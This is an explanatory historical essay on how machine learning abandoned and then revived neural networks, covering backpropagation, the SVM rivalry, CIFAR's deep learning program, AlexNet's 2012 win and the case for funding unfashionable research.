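# The neural network winter, CIFAR's "deep learning conspiracy" and the case for contrarian research bets

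## Why machine learning turned away from neural networks, 1986 to 2003

From the mid-1990s to about 2012, most leading researchers in machine learning and computer vision neglected neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun worked to revive it, with modest funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) starting in 2004. In 2012, a network from Hinton's laboratory won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. People now cite the episode to defend unfashionable research and ever larger AI systems, and to warn about expert forecasts.

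### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, which in the 1980s usually squashed it to a value between 0 and 1. The bottom layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The top layer gives the answer, such as a score for each digit from 0 to 9. Researchers call the layers in between "hidden" because the training data do not specify what their units should compute. Hidden layers are attractive because their units can learn to respond to features, such as an edge or a crossing of pen strokes, that no programmer has described.

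Training means finding weights that give the right answers. One way is to change a single weight slightly, test the network on some examples, keep the change if the results improve, and go on to the next weight. This works, but it is far too slow for a network with thousands of weights. Backpropagation calculates the changes for all the weights together. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and then works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It adjusts every weight a little and repeats the process, so that the gap between actual and desired output shrinks (Plaut and Hinton, 1987).

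In networks with many layers, the error signal can shrink at each step of the backward sweep. In a chain with one unit per layer and a weight of 0.5 on each connection, each step back multiplies the signal by that weight and by the slope of the squashing curve. For the usual curve the slope is at most 0.25, so the signal is multiplied by at most 0.125. An error of 1 at the output becomes at most 0.125 one layer down and about 0.0002 four layers down, where the weights change roughly four thousand times more slowly than those at the top.

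Real layers have many units whose signals add together, but because the weights are random, the signals partly cancel. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt's *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) uses starting weights with a typical size of 0.05. A hundred such weights together carry back about half the signal (√100 × 0.05 = 0.5), the same as the single weight in the chain. This does little harm in a network with one or two hidden layers, but with eight or ten, the lower layers barely learn.

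### From the 1986 paper to the banks

Researchers took up backpropagation after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented it in *Nature* in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on the podcast *Machine Learning*, that several groups had invented backpropagation earlier, and that the new contribution was to show it could learn representations, meaning useful internal descriptions of the data. To demonstrate this, Hinton broke the information in family trees into triples (a person, a relation, a second person) and trained a network to predict the third item from the first two.

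LeCun, who spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto, applied the method to images. He built what became the convolutional network, in which a small filter with learned weights slides across the whole picture. A 5-by-5 filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, whereas an ordinary unit connected to a 29-by-29 image needs 841. The design also makes use of the fact that neighboring pixels are related, which an ordinary network ignores. Simard and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary network would do exactly as well if one shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way and retrained it.

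In October 1988 LeCun joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, where Larry Jackel's group had about 7,000 images of handwritten zip-code digits, a huge collection for the time. LeCun recalled to Mitchell, in another episode of *Machine Learning*, that his network had beaten every earlier result on them within two months. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, dates the use of the Bell Labs technology in NCR's commercial check-reading machines to 1996. In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, LeCun told Piatetsky in 2014 that one of these systems was reading 10 to 20% of all checks in the United States at some point in the late 1990s. The figure is LeCun's own, but even half of it would be a large industrial success, at a time when researchers were losing interest in neural networks.

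### The rival down the corridor

The support vector machine (SVM), the method that displaced neural networks, came out of the same department. Vladimir Vapnik, a theorist who had begun his career in the Soviet Union and had an office near LeCun's, developed it with his colleagues in the early 1990s.

An SVM treats each training example as a point in space that belongs to one of two classes. Many straight borders may separate the classes, and the SVM uses the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Those nearest points, called the support vectors, alone determine the border, so deleting all the others would not move it.

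Few real problems can be solved with a straight border, so the method first expands the input with extra features, such as the products of all pairs of pixels. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels and 614,656 such products. The "kernel trick" avoids calculating them. Multiplying two images pixel by pixel, adding up the results and squaring the sum gives exactly the same answer as comparing all 614,656 products. Isabelle Guyon, who worked with Vapnik, proposed the trick, which came from an algorithm that three Soviet researchers had published in the 1960s. Guyon (2016) recalls in *Data Mining History* that Vapnik resisted at first because the algorithm's inventors had belonged to a competing team at his old institute. Bernhard Boser, a colleague of Guyon and Vapnik, tried it anyway.

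In his 2012 online course on neural networks, Hinton gave a fair account of why researchers preferred SVMs: they took less expertise to use, produced repeatable results and had a much better theory. Their results are repeatable because an SVM learns only one layer of weights and its training problem is convex. This means that the error has the shape of a single bowl, so every path downhill ends at the same bottom. A neural network's error has many valleys, and the one in which training stops depends on the network's random starting weights.

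SVMs also did well in tests. On MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, an SVM misread 1.4% of the test digits and a plain two-layer network 1.6%, according to a table in LeCun's 2007 lecture slides, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* Convolutional networks did better, at 0.8% or less. When researchers added slightly distorted copies of the digits to the training set, a variant of the SVM reached 0.6% in the comparison by Simard and colleagues, matching their convolutional network (LeCun's table puts that SVM at 0.8%). The network reached 0.4%, the best result reported by 2003, only with a new and more elaborate kind of distortion. SVMs were therefore easier to use, more accurate than ordinary networks on MNIST and close to the best specialized ones, so a researcher in 2000 could choose them without being prejudiced against neural networks.

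### What LeCun and Vapnik disagreed about

LeCun admired the mathematics of SVMs but thought they left out the problem that mattered, learning the features. In the conversation with Piatetsky he described an SVM as a simple two-layer system. The first layer stores training examples and measures how much a new input resembles each one. The second adds up these similarities with suitable weights. LeCun once called this "glorified template matching", which got him into trouble.

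Templates work poorly because a small change in a scene alters almost every pixel. If an object moves sideways or is lit from the other side, it no longer matches the stored picture. A system that compares raw pixels would need examples for every combination of position, lighting and background. A network with several layers can handle this variation in stages.

LeCun's slides use parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even, to show that deeper circuits can need far fewer gates. For 20 bits, a tree of two-input gates needs 19 gates, while a standard two-layer circuit needs 524,288, one for every pattern with an odd number of ones. A theorem that shallow systems can represent any function therefore doesn't guarantee that those systems are small enough to build.

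Vapnik's reply concerned capacity, roughly the range of patterns a learning system can fit. A system with too much capacity can memorize its training examples and then fail on new ones. An SVM with a narrow kernel, which counts only very close matches as similar, can always fit the training set perfectly, but Vapnik could point to two known quantities that controlled its error on new data, the width of the kernel and the number of examples that carry weight. He worried that neural networks had no equally good control. LeCun agreed that the issue was important but thought it mattered more that a system could compute a complicated function with limited computation. He also noted that mathematical bounds existed for networks too. In 1995, Jackel and Vapnik made bets about the theory and future of large networks.

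By 2007 LeCun had trained an SVM and a convolutional network on 291,600 stereo images of objects, shifted in position and placed against cluttered backgrounds. The SVM got 43.3% of the test images wrong and the convolutional network 7.8%. When he replaced the network's last layer with an SVM trained on the features underneath, the error fell to 5.9%. These results are good evidence that the SVM was an excellent classifier that lacked features of its own. They are weaker evidence against SVMs as vision researchers used them, because those researchers usually designed features by hand instead of feeding in raw pixels. Whether learned features could beat hand-designed ones on ordinary photographs was still an open question.

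LeCun also told Mitchell that it is "completely wrong methodologically" to prefer one piece of engineering because its theory is easier when another works better. The principle is hard to dispute, but its application to the 1990s depends on how often neural networks did work better. KDnuggets' *Talking Machine*, a summary of a joint interview with the three revivalists, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, reports that in the 1990s methods that were easier to apply did as well as neural networks or better on many problems.

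### Hinton's diagnosis

Networks with many layers disappointed, and Hinton said in the 2012 course that people at the time concluded backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers. Convolutional networks were a known exception, but other deep networks did little beyond toy examples. Recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, had raised the highest hopes and were the biggest disappointment.

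Hinton's own explanation was that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labeled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers had also started their networks with weights that were typically too small, so the error signal died out on its way back, as in the chain of units above. Slides for a later course at the University of Waterloo attribute larger figures to Hinton, with data thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. The slides also list a fourth mistake, the wrong choice of curve inside each unit.

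Hinton's factor grew from thousands to millions. It seems to describe the widening gap between the 1990s and whatever networks were succeeding when he spoke, rather than a measurement. Evidence from before the revival does support the direction of his claim. Simard and colleagues observed in 2003 that hardware had become about 30 times faster in eight years, which let them train for hundreds of passes through the data. They judged MNIST too small for most algorithms to generalize properly, and suggested that some of neural networks' notorious "arcane" tricks had only been ways of coping with slow machines.

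If Hinton is right, the researchers who left neural networks had sensible reasons, but they mistook a shortage of computing power and labeled data for a permanent defect of the method. He thought an SVM was a sensible choice for problems typical of statistics, which have perhaps a hundred measurements per case, a lot of noise and little structure. Problems such as vision and speech have far more measurements and an intricate structure, and in 1998 nobody had the computers or the labeled data to show what a large network could do with them.

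### How cold was the winter?

People who lived through this period remember it as bitter. LeCun told Mitchell that neural networks became "the topic of mockery". Bengio recalled having to pressure his students to work on them, because the students were afraid that conferences would reject their papers, as quite often happened. For *La revanche des neurones* (2018), the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières interviewed French computer scientists about the years from 1995 to 2007. One remembered that when LeCun came as a visiting professor, nobody in the laboratory wanted to go to lunch with him. Another said that supporters of SVMs answered every paper on neural networks with the same objection, that it wasn't convex.

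People recounted all of these memories after neural networks had succeeded, and they may have exaggerated the hardship because it made a better story. The most valuable testimony therefore comes from a 2003 paper, written before anyone knew the networks would succeed. In it, Simard and colleagues reported that the organizers of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine learning conference, had pointed out in 2000 that the words "neural networks" in a paper's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while "support vector machines" correlated positively. The paper does not give the size of the effect, and the papers that still used the old label may have been weaker.

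According to the same paper, networks had been "extremely popular" in the early 1990s and had fallen out of favor in the previous five years, which puts the turn at about 1998. Other accounts from the period fit that date better than a winter starting in 1995. Bienenstock and Geman's *Comment* (1994), a skeptical note in a statistics journal, called the standard networks very popular, though not really new. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, who had been refereeing papers for NIPS, described a network trained by backpropagation as the "current panacea" in machine learning. He also noticed a growing emphasis on mathematical theory in the papers, which he considered unnecessary for progress. That emphasis would soon favor SVMs.

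Haigh, who studied computer science at Manchester in those years, recalls in Communications of the ACM that neural networks were "a new, exciting thing" to computer scientists of the mid-1990s. Manchester added them to its second-year AI course, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave them one of the 27 chapters in their 1995 AI textbook, which soon became standard. But Haigh agrees that the field stayed marginal until the 2010s.

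Citation data show that the world had not stopped using neural networks during the winter. Cardon and colleagues compared about 106,000 publications on neural networks with about 65,000 on symbolic AI, the older tradition of hand-written rules and logic, and found that the neural network literature became clearly dominant in the mid-1990s. This does not disprove the winter, because symbolic AI was collapsing at the time and almost any rival would have overtaken it. Neither set includes SVMs, the competitor that mattered. The search also covered every discipline in the database, so an engineer's paper that used a small network to model a chemical plant counts as much as a paper at NIPS.

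Many people still used neural networks during the winter. Companies ran them to detect credit card fraud, and psychologists continued to build models of the mind with them. Hinton has called the idea that a few people kept a torch burning "a nice myth". He said it was true within artificial intelligence but not within psychology, where many believed in the approach but could not make it work. The winter was a loss of standing at a handful of conferences from the late 1990s on. That was serious for young researchers, because their careers depended on papers at those conferences.

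Even LeCun's own group at AT&T moved away from neural networks. When the company split up in 1996, the engineers who sold the check readers went to Lucent, while LeCun stayed at AT&T. The patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where LeCun told Mitchell nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun became head of his department, saw that interest had moved elsewhere, and decided to stop working on neural networks and machine learning. From about 1996 to 2001 he worked on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents so that people could read them over the internet. His long paper on the check-reading system appeared in 1998, when, by his account, the community no longer cared. He left AT&T in early 2002, intending to return to neural networks, this time for computer vision, and became a professor at New York University in 2003.

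## From the CIFAR program to the 2012 image-recognition result

### A "kind of weird" group asks for money

By the time LeCun reached New York University, Hinton had returned to Toronto after a few years in Britain and wanted to gather the researchers who still believed in neural networks. CIFAR suited this purpose because it appoints university scientists as fellows and pays for them to work together on a broad question for years. It has no laboratories of its own. Hinton had joined its first program, on AI and robotics, in 1987. He told Liz Do, who profiled him for CIFAR in *Reach 2025* (2025), that he moved to Canada partly because of the fellowship offer.

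The new program grew out of a meeting at the Metropolitan Hotel in Vancouver. About 15 people, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, made their case to Mel Silverman, who recommended to CIFAR which programs to approve. Silverman listed their disciplines on a whiteboard. One of the group admitted that they were "kind of weird", but said that if CIFAR wanted a high-risk, adventurous group, this was the one.

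Silverman explained his reasons to a reporter twelve years later. He was a physician and thought his profession tended to question authority. He had noticed that the others went quiet and listened whenever Hinton spoke. He also liked that the problem was ambitious and that the group was willing to risk its standing for it. None of these reasons was a technical judgment on whether neural networks would work, and most computer scientists at the time would have said they wouldn't.

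The program, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP), began in 2004, and Hinton led it for ten years. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) quotes the proposal, which Hinton wrote with Bengio, the vision researcher David Fleet and others. They wanted to find out how the brain "learns and interprets visual information" and to build machines that learn as people do. Early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung and Max Welling from abroad, and Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas from within Canada.

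Silverman persuaded CIFAR to commit about $10 million over ten years, which some later accounts mistakenly report as $10 million a year. The $10 million total is a round number from the press, and Sandusky's history for CIFAR mentions no sum. Divided among the eleven early members whom Sandusky names, about $1 million a year would be some $90,000 each, before travel costs. That was too little to run a laboratory, and the members had other support. Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, credits Canada's national science council, NSERC, as well as CIFAR with funding the research, although press accounts have called CIFAR practically the only organization that backed neural networks in those years.

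CIFAR's money mostly went toward bringing together researchers who were isolated in their own departments. The members met regularly, and in a video that CIFAR (2025) made with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, one of the three credits the real advances to a community of students and collaborators and to the brainstorming at these meetings. In 2005 the program added a week-long summer school in Toronto for 28 participants chosen by competition. Hinton modeled it on the connectionist summer schools of the 1980s. LeCun had presented his own early version of backpropagation at one of those schools as a student.

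The August 2007 timetable in CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) shows how seriously the group took the brain. It lists lectures on biological vision, illusions of lightness and what happens when the two eyes see different pictures, alongside tutorials by Hinton and Bengio. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who later helped build the winning network of 2012, gave one of the 21 shorter talks.

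The funding also gave the researchers time. The program was eight years old when that network won, and a funder that expected a practical result within three or four years would have seen little beyond the recognition of handwritten digits.

### The conspiracy and its new name

LeCun told Piatetsky that around 2003 he, Hinton and Bengio had started "a kind of 'conspiracy'". They wanted to renew the machine learning community's interest in learning representations, rather than training simple classifiers on hand-designed features. The word was a joke, and the plan was not secret. Intel's *The Oral History of AI* places LeCun's joke about a "deep learning conspiracy" between 1996 and 2002, when he had given up neural networks, but his own date fits the start of the CIFAR program better.

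The CIFAR researchers' main obstacle was peer review. A conference sends each submitted paper to a few other researchers, and while almost nobody worked on neural networks, the reviewers knew little about them and didn't want to hear more. LeCun told Mitchell that this began to change around 2007 or 2008, when enough people were interested for the papers to reach reviewers who understood them. The community thus had to reach a certain size before its work could get a fair reading, and meetings and summer schools are a cheap way to help a community grow.

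The field's old name had become a handicap, so they also began to use the name "deep learning", which covered any system that learns through several nonlinear steps in a row. LeCun says none of them remembers who thought of the term.

In 2007 the CIFAR group proposed a deep learning workshop to NIPS. LeCun says the organizers refused, so the group held a "pirate workshop" with CIFAR's money. Hundreds of people came, and LeCun considers the workshop the rebirth of the field.

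The word "pirate" exaggerates the hostility. *Neuro-Thursday*, a page on the NIPS website, advertised the event as the "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting", on the afternoon of December 6, with free admission and a free bus afterward to Whistler, where the official workshops took place. Hinton also gave an official NIPS tutorial on his new deep networks in 2007. But on December 7 LeCun presented slides in which he diagnosed the NIPS community with an "acute convexivitis epidemic" and described machine learning as swinging between "defeatism and denial". NIPS in 2007 seems to have been divided about neural networks rather than closed to them. By 2010 it was hosting an official workshop, *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*.

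### Training one layer at a time

The excitement in 2007 came from a training method. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, published by Hinton, Osindero and Teh in 2006, showed how to train a network with several hidden layers without relying on an error signal that had to pass from the top layer down through all the others without fading. Each layer learned from the layer directly below it, and most of the training didn't require labeled images.

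Their network for handwritten digits had 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Training started with only the pixels and the first hidden layer. The two formed a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a pair of layers with connections between them but none within either layer. Each unit is on or off, and the weighted sum of its inputs determines the probability that it is on.

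The program shows the RBM an image and lets the hidden units switch on or off. It then runs the same weights in the other direction, so that the hidden units produce an image of their own, the reconstruction, and finally lets the hidden units respond to that. Each weight changes according to the rule

Δw = ε × (how often the pixel and the hidden unit are on together for real images − how often they are on together for reconstructions),

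where ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together more often for real images than for reconstructions, the weight between them grows. Learning settles down when the two rates match. To get there with fewer hidden units than pixels, the hidden units have to pick up regularities in the images, such as pieces of pen strokes.

The program then freezes these weights and trains the second layer in the same way, treating the activity of the first hidden layer as a new set of images. It uses labels only at the top, where ten extra units, one for each digit, join the last pair of layers. Finally, a slower procedure called fine-tuning adjusts all the weights together.

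The paper's theory explains why one can build such a network layer by layer. If a lawn is wet, rain and a sprinkler are both likely causes, but learning that it rained makes the sprinkler less likely. Hidden units that could account for the same pixels depend on each other in this way, so one can't work out separately whether each unit is on, and 500 units have 2^500 combinations. Hinton and colleagues found an arrangement of the layers above that exactly cancels these dependencies, so each unit can be worked out on its own.

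The finished network misread 1.25% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, compared with 1.4% for the SVM and 1.53 to 1.60% for ordinary backpropagation. Its lead over the SVM was only 15 digits, which could be luck. The table in LeCun's 2007 slides also lists a version of Hinton's method, fine-tuned with backpropagation, at 0.95%. Convolutional networks still did better than both versions.

The result was a modest advance in digit recognition, but it impressed people because a network with three hidden layers had trained properly and had at least matched the SVM at classification, the task SVMs were designed for. The network could also run in reverse. With the label fixed at 2, it generated one plausible 2 after another, which suggested that it had learned more about digits than how to tell them apart.

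LeCun's group used a variant in which each stage has an encoder, which turns the input into features, and a decoder, which produces an approximation of the input from them. The stage learns by reducing the difference between the two versions. When LeCun initialized the first layer of a convolutional network with filters learned this way, the error on MNIST fell from 0.70% to 0.60%, and with distorted copies of the digits added to the training set it fell from 0.49% to 0.39%, a gain each time of ten digits in 10,000. These were record results, but a convolutional network with random starting weights did almost as well, which in hindsight hinted that pretraining mattered less than the group concluded at the time. LeCun told Mitchell that all of them, Ng included, were "obsessed" with unsupervised learning, because they thought a very deep network could not be trained unless each layer already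 did something useful before backpropagation began.

### Speech gives way first

Speech recognition was the first large industrial field in which researchers changed their minds about neural networks. Recognizers at the time cut the sound into short overlapping windows, scored how likely each window was to belong to each of the language's basic sounds, and searched for the sequence of words that best fitted the scores. In the summer of 2009, Hinton's students replaced the scoring step with a deep network they had pretrained layer by layer. Hinton worked on the idea with Li Deng of Microsoft.

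*Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes the result as better than anything companies had produced in three decades. Microsoft and IBM took two of the students as interns. A third, Navdeep Jaitly, wanted to stay in Canada, so he and Hinton offered the technique to BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, which turned it down. Jaitly went to Google, which built the technology into its Android phones.

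The gains grew when companies applied the networks to more speech. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft cut the share of wrong words in recorded telephone conversations by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. They trained the network on 309 hours of speech. In a joint review the next year, Hinton's group and researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote that the older method had needed about 2,000 hours to reach the same accuracy. Richard Rashid, then head of research at Microsoft, called the improvement "the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979", according to Intel's history.

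By 2011, speech recognition research had therefore produced good evidence that deep networks worked on a hard practical problem, but most computer vision researchers did not follow that field.

### A rejection in computer vision

In late 2011 LeCun and his colleagues submitted a paper to CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. They had trained a convolutional network to label every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. LeCun told Mitchell that the network matched or beat the best existing systems on a dataset of only a few thousand images and was 50 times faster than the nearest competitor.

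All three reviews were very negative. One objection, as LeCun remembers it, was that there was no reason to learn features that could be built in by hand. He thinks the reviewers mostly refused to believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well. LeCun had been program chair of CVPR himself and knew the current chair could do nothing, but he still wrote to him, saying he would tell his students not to bother submitting there. The machine learning conference ICML accepted the paper.

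This is one side of the story, from an author whose paper was rejected. Hinton and his students, who were allies but had not written that paper, give a similar account in the 2017 reprint of their own paper on the 2012 contest. They recall that the conference objected to neural networks for offering no insight into how to design a vision system. This was a real scientific objection, because many vision researchers wanted to understand how seeing works. A network that learned its features from examples explained little about that, even when it gave the right answers.

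### AlexNet

A yearly contest settled the matter. It was based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled. Contestants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and their programs then classified new images. The main measure was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct category was not among the program's five guesses. This is fairer than counting a single guess, since a photograph may show a dog, a ball and a sofa while its label mentions only the ball. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

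SVMs trained on hand-designed features had won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011, with little progress from one year to the next. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the network now called AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which still used hand-designed features.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes AlexNet, which had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. LeCun would have recognized the design from the 1990s. The main difference was size, with 60 million weights in AlexNet compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

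A few newer techniques made this size manageable. The units used a different curve, the rectified linear function, which outputs zero when the weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. When the sum is positive, the slope is 1, so the curve no longer weakens the error signal. In the chain of single units with weights of 0.5, an error of 1 at the top would then reach four layers down as about 0.06 instead of 0.0002.

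The network had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training images, so it could also have memorized its training set. To prevent this, the team trained it on randomly shifted and mirrored pieces of each picture. They also used "dropout", which switches off a random half of the units in two of the upper layers at every training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games. Understanding AI estimates that they were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed years.

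The winning figure slightly overstates the design's performance, because it came from averaging the answers of seven networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%, which was still 8 points better than the runner-up in a contest where the previous year's winner had barely improved on the record. The result also settled the question that LeCun's 2007 experiments had left open, in favor of learned features.

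Krizhevsky presented the work to a packed room at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. He did not explain what a convolutional network was. LeCun, who was there, told Mitchell that only a handful of people in the audience knew, and that to the others it was a "UFO". According to Understanding AI, LeCun stood up afterward and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

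Researchers who had ignored the technique for over a decade then adopted it in about two years. LeCun says that using neural networks kept a paper out of CVPR in 2012 but had become a requirement by 2014. He exaggerates both the initial resistance and the later acceptance, but opinion did shift in that direction. Companies moved even faster. Within months, Google paid $44 million for the small firm that Hinton and his two students had set up, and at the end of 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to start a research laboratory.

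### What the group had got wrong

AlexNet used no unsupervised pretraining. Its weights started as small random numbers and were trained only on labeled images, using backpropagation, the method of 1986. Two of the seven networks in the contest entry were first trained on a larger part of ImageNet, which was also labeled. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they had left out unsupervised pretraining to keep the experiments simple but still expected it to help. Others had already trained deep networks without it, including the group in Switzerland led by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who claims priority for much of deep learning.

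The three leaders of the revival correctly predicted that deep networks would win but misjudged what it would take. LeCun admits this in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*. He recalls that vision datasets used to have only a few thousand training images, which convolutional networks learned perfectly, but the networks did not do well on new ones. His group therefore devised rectification, contrast normalization and unsupervised pretraining, which brought the networks close to the performance of the classical systems. He says all of this is "rendered moot" by lots of data and very large networks on fast computers.

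That goes too far, because AlexNet used rectified units and a form of normalization. LeCun told Mitchell, more carefully, that such tricks made pretraining unnecessary. Pretraining was the only item on his list of three that was dropped, and the group had bet the most on it. It had made sense when labeled images were scarce, but it lost most of its value for image recognition once there were a million of them.

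The mistake was still useful. LeCun told Piatetsky that the conspiracy first gained traction in 2006 and 2007 mainly because of the results on pretraining, and those results drew students into the field. Sutskever, who gave a talk on restricted Boltzmann machines at the 2007 summer school, helped build the 2012 network, which did not use them.

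## What the episode shows about funding neglected research

### The argument and who makes it

CIFAR spent about $10 million over ten years on a group that most of its field had dismissed. Within months of AlexNet, Google paid more than four times that sum for Hinton's three-person company, and the group's methods underlie nearly all current AI. Many people conclude that funders should make more small, long-term grants to researchers whose ideas are out of favor.

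Extra money can do more for neglected research than for popular research, so the case for funding it doesn't rest only on one lucky grant. Another million dollars adds little to a popular method that already has money, students and friendly reviewers, but it may decide whether a method with very few researchers survives. Ordinary grant committees are likely to miss such chances because their members are experts in the field, the same people who turned away from the method.

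CIFAR makes this case itself in Do's profile of Hinton for the institute, which presents his Nobel Prize as the reward for a "long game". The profile also says that CIFAR predicted AI's potential, but this gives it too much credit, since Silverman had judged the people and their ambition. Hinton adds that basic research often has no effect for many years, so politicians can't easily claim credit for it and need encouragement to keep funding it. In 2017, Canada's government gave CIFAR C$125 million to run a national AI strategy.

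LeCun asks for the same patience from employers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that an idea can take up to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. He adds that managers who steer scientists closely will get only the results they expect, and that breakthroughs need "a very long leash".

Canada captured only part of the benefit. Hemmadi describes a reunion in California of people who had studied together in Hinton's laboratory. Most had left Canada long before, at least half of them for California. One of them, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, thinks he might have stayed if the Vector Institute, Toronto's AI research center, had existed when he left in 2016. These departures don't matter to a funder that wants knowledge for the world, but they should make the precedent less attractive to a government hoping for a domestic industry.

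### How much depended on CIFAR

Other funders had supported the three for years. Bell Labs paid for the convolutional network. Hinton set up a neuroscience unit at University College London with money from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation. In Canada, he and Bengio had grants from NSERC, the national science council, and held federally funded research chairs. LeCun's laboratory in New York took part in a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a convolutional network learned to judge from camera images where a robot could drive.

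CIFAR's contribution was harder to replace than its small share of the money suggests. It paid for the meetings and the 2007 workshop that helped rebuild a community of neural network researchers, whereas an ordinary grant pays for one project in one laboratory.

The best evidence on whether deep learning would have succeeded without CIFAR comes from a rival, Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, had worked on neural networks throughout the winter. In 2015 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun reviewed their field in *Nature* and wrote that a group brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep networks around 2006. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber (2015) accuses the three of citing one another heavily and leaving out the people who came first.

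Schmidhuber's long list of earlier work includes Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a learning method for deep networks in 1965 and described an eight-layer network in 1971, and Seppo Linnainmaa, who published the modern form of backpropagation in 1970. Schmidhuber's group pretrained stacks of recurrent networks without labels in the early 1990s, over a decade before Hinton's layer-by-layer method. By his account, the group had largely replaced this pretraining with purely supervised training by the end of the 1990s.

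His later results matter more to the funding argument than these questions of priority. In 2010 his group trained an ordinary deep network on a graphics chip, using backpropagation and distorted copies of the MNIST digits, and set a record error of 0.35%. In 2011 the group's convolutional networks, also running on graphics chips, won a traffic-sign contest in Silicon Valley. They recognized 99.46% of the signs, compared with 98.84% for people and 98.31% for a network from LeCun's laboratory. The group's funders included the Swiss and German science foundations and the European Union.

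The trio's replies mostly concern credit. LeCun told the *New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he didn't deserve. Hinton wrote on Reddit in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that he and his coauthors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they didn't know the history. The two camps disagree less about the technology than they appear to. Schmidhuber calls AlexNet "very similar" to his group's 2011 system, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in the AlexNet paper that their architecture somewhat resembles one of the Swiss networks.

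The traffic-sign contest did not win computer vision researchers over to neural networks, probably because it was much easier than ImageNet. It had 43 kinds of sign, designed to be easy to tell apart, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs. But the contest shows that by 2011 a group outside the CIFAR program had combined convolutional networks, backpropagation and graphics chips. Communications of the ACM credits the revival to groups in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano, all outside the traditional centers of AI. Without CIFAR, someone would probably have produced a result like AlexNet's within a few years.

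A grant can be worth making even if it only speeds up progress. Suppose deep learning is worth $10 billion a year to the world, an invented figure that is probably too low. Getting it one month earlier is then worth about $830 million, or 83 times what CIFAR spent. If CIFAR deserves a tenth of the credit for that month, the grant would still have returned about eight times its cost. Schmidhuber's critique therefore refutes the claim that CIFAR saved deep learning, but not the case for the grant.

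### Two other unpopular bets

AlexNet also needed a million labeled photographs and inexpensive hardware that could do enormous amounts of arithmetic, and both came from people who were working on other things.

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She had already built a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs did better with more varied data. After reading an estimate that people recognize about 30,000 kinds of objects, she decided to collect pictures of nearly all of them. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far". Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, and three people checked each of the 14 million images.

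ImageNet got a poor reception. The leading vision conference accepted Li's paper in 2009 but gave it only a poster slot. Eleven teams entered the first contest in 2010, and fewer entered the second. When the winning results barely improved, Li began to wonder whether the bet had failed. She hadn't built ImageNet for neural networks, which she recalls regarding as "a dusty artifact", and she was incredulous when one won the contest.

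CUDA, the software that lets scientists use Nvidia's graphics chips for general calculation, was a much more expensive bet. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced it in 2006 with uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration in mind. Nvidia spent billions on a market that hardly existed. Its share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, partly because of the financial crisis, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. Training neural networks turned out to suit the chips well, because a program can split backpropagation into thousands of small calculations and do them at the same time.

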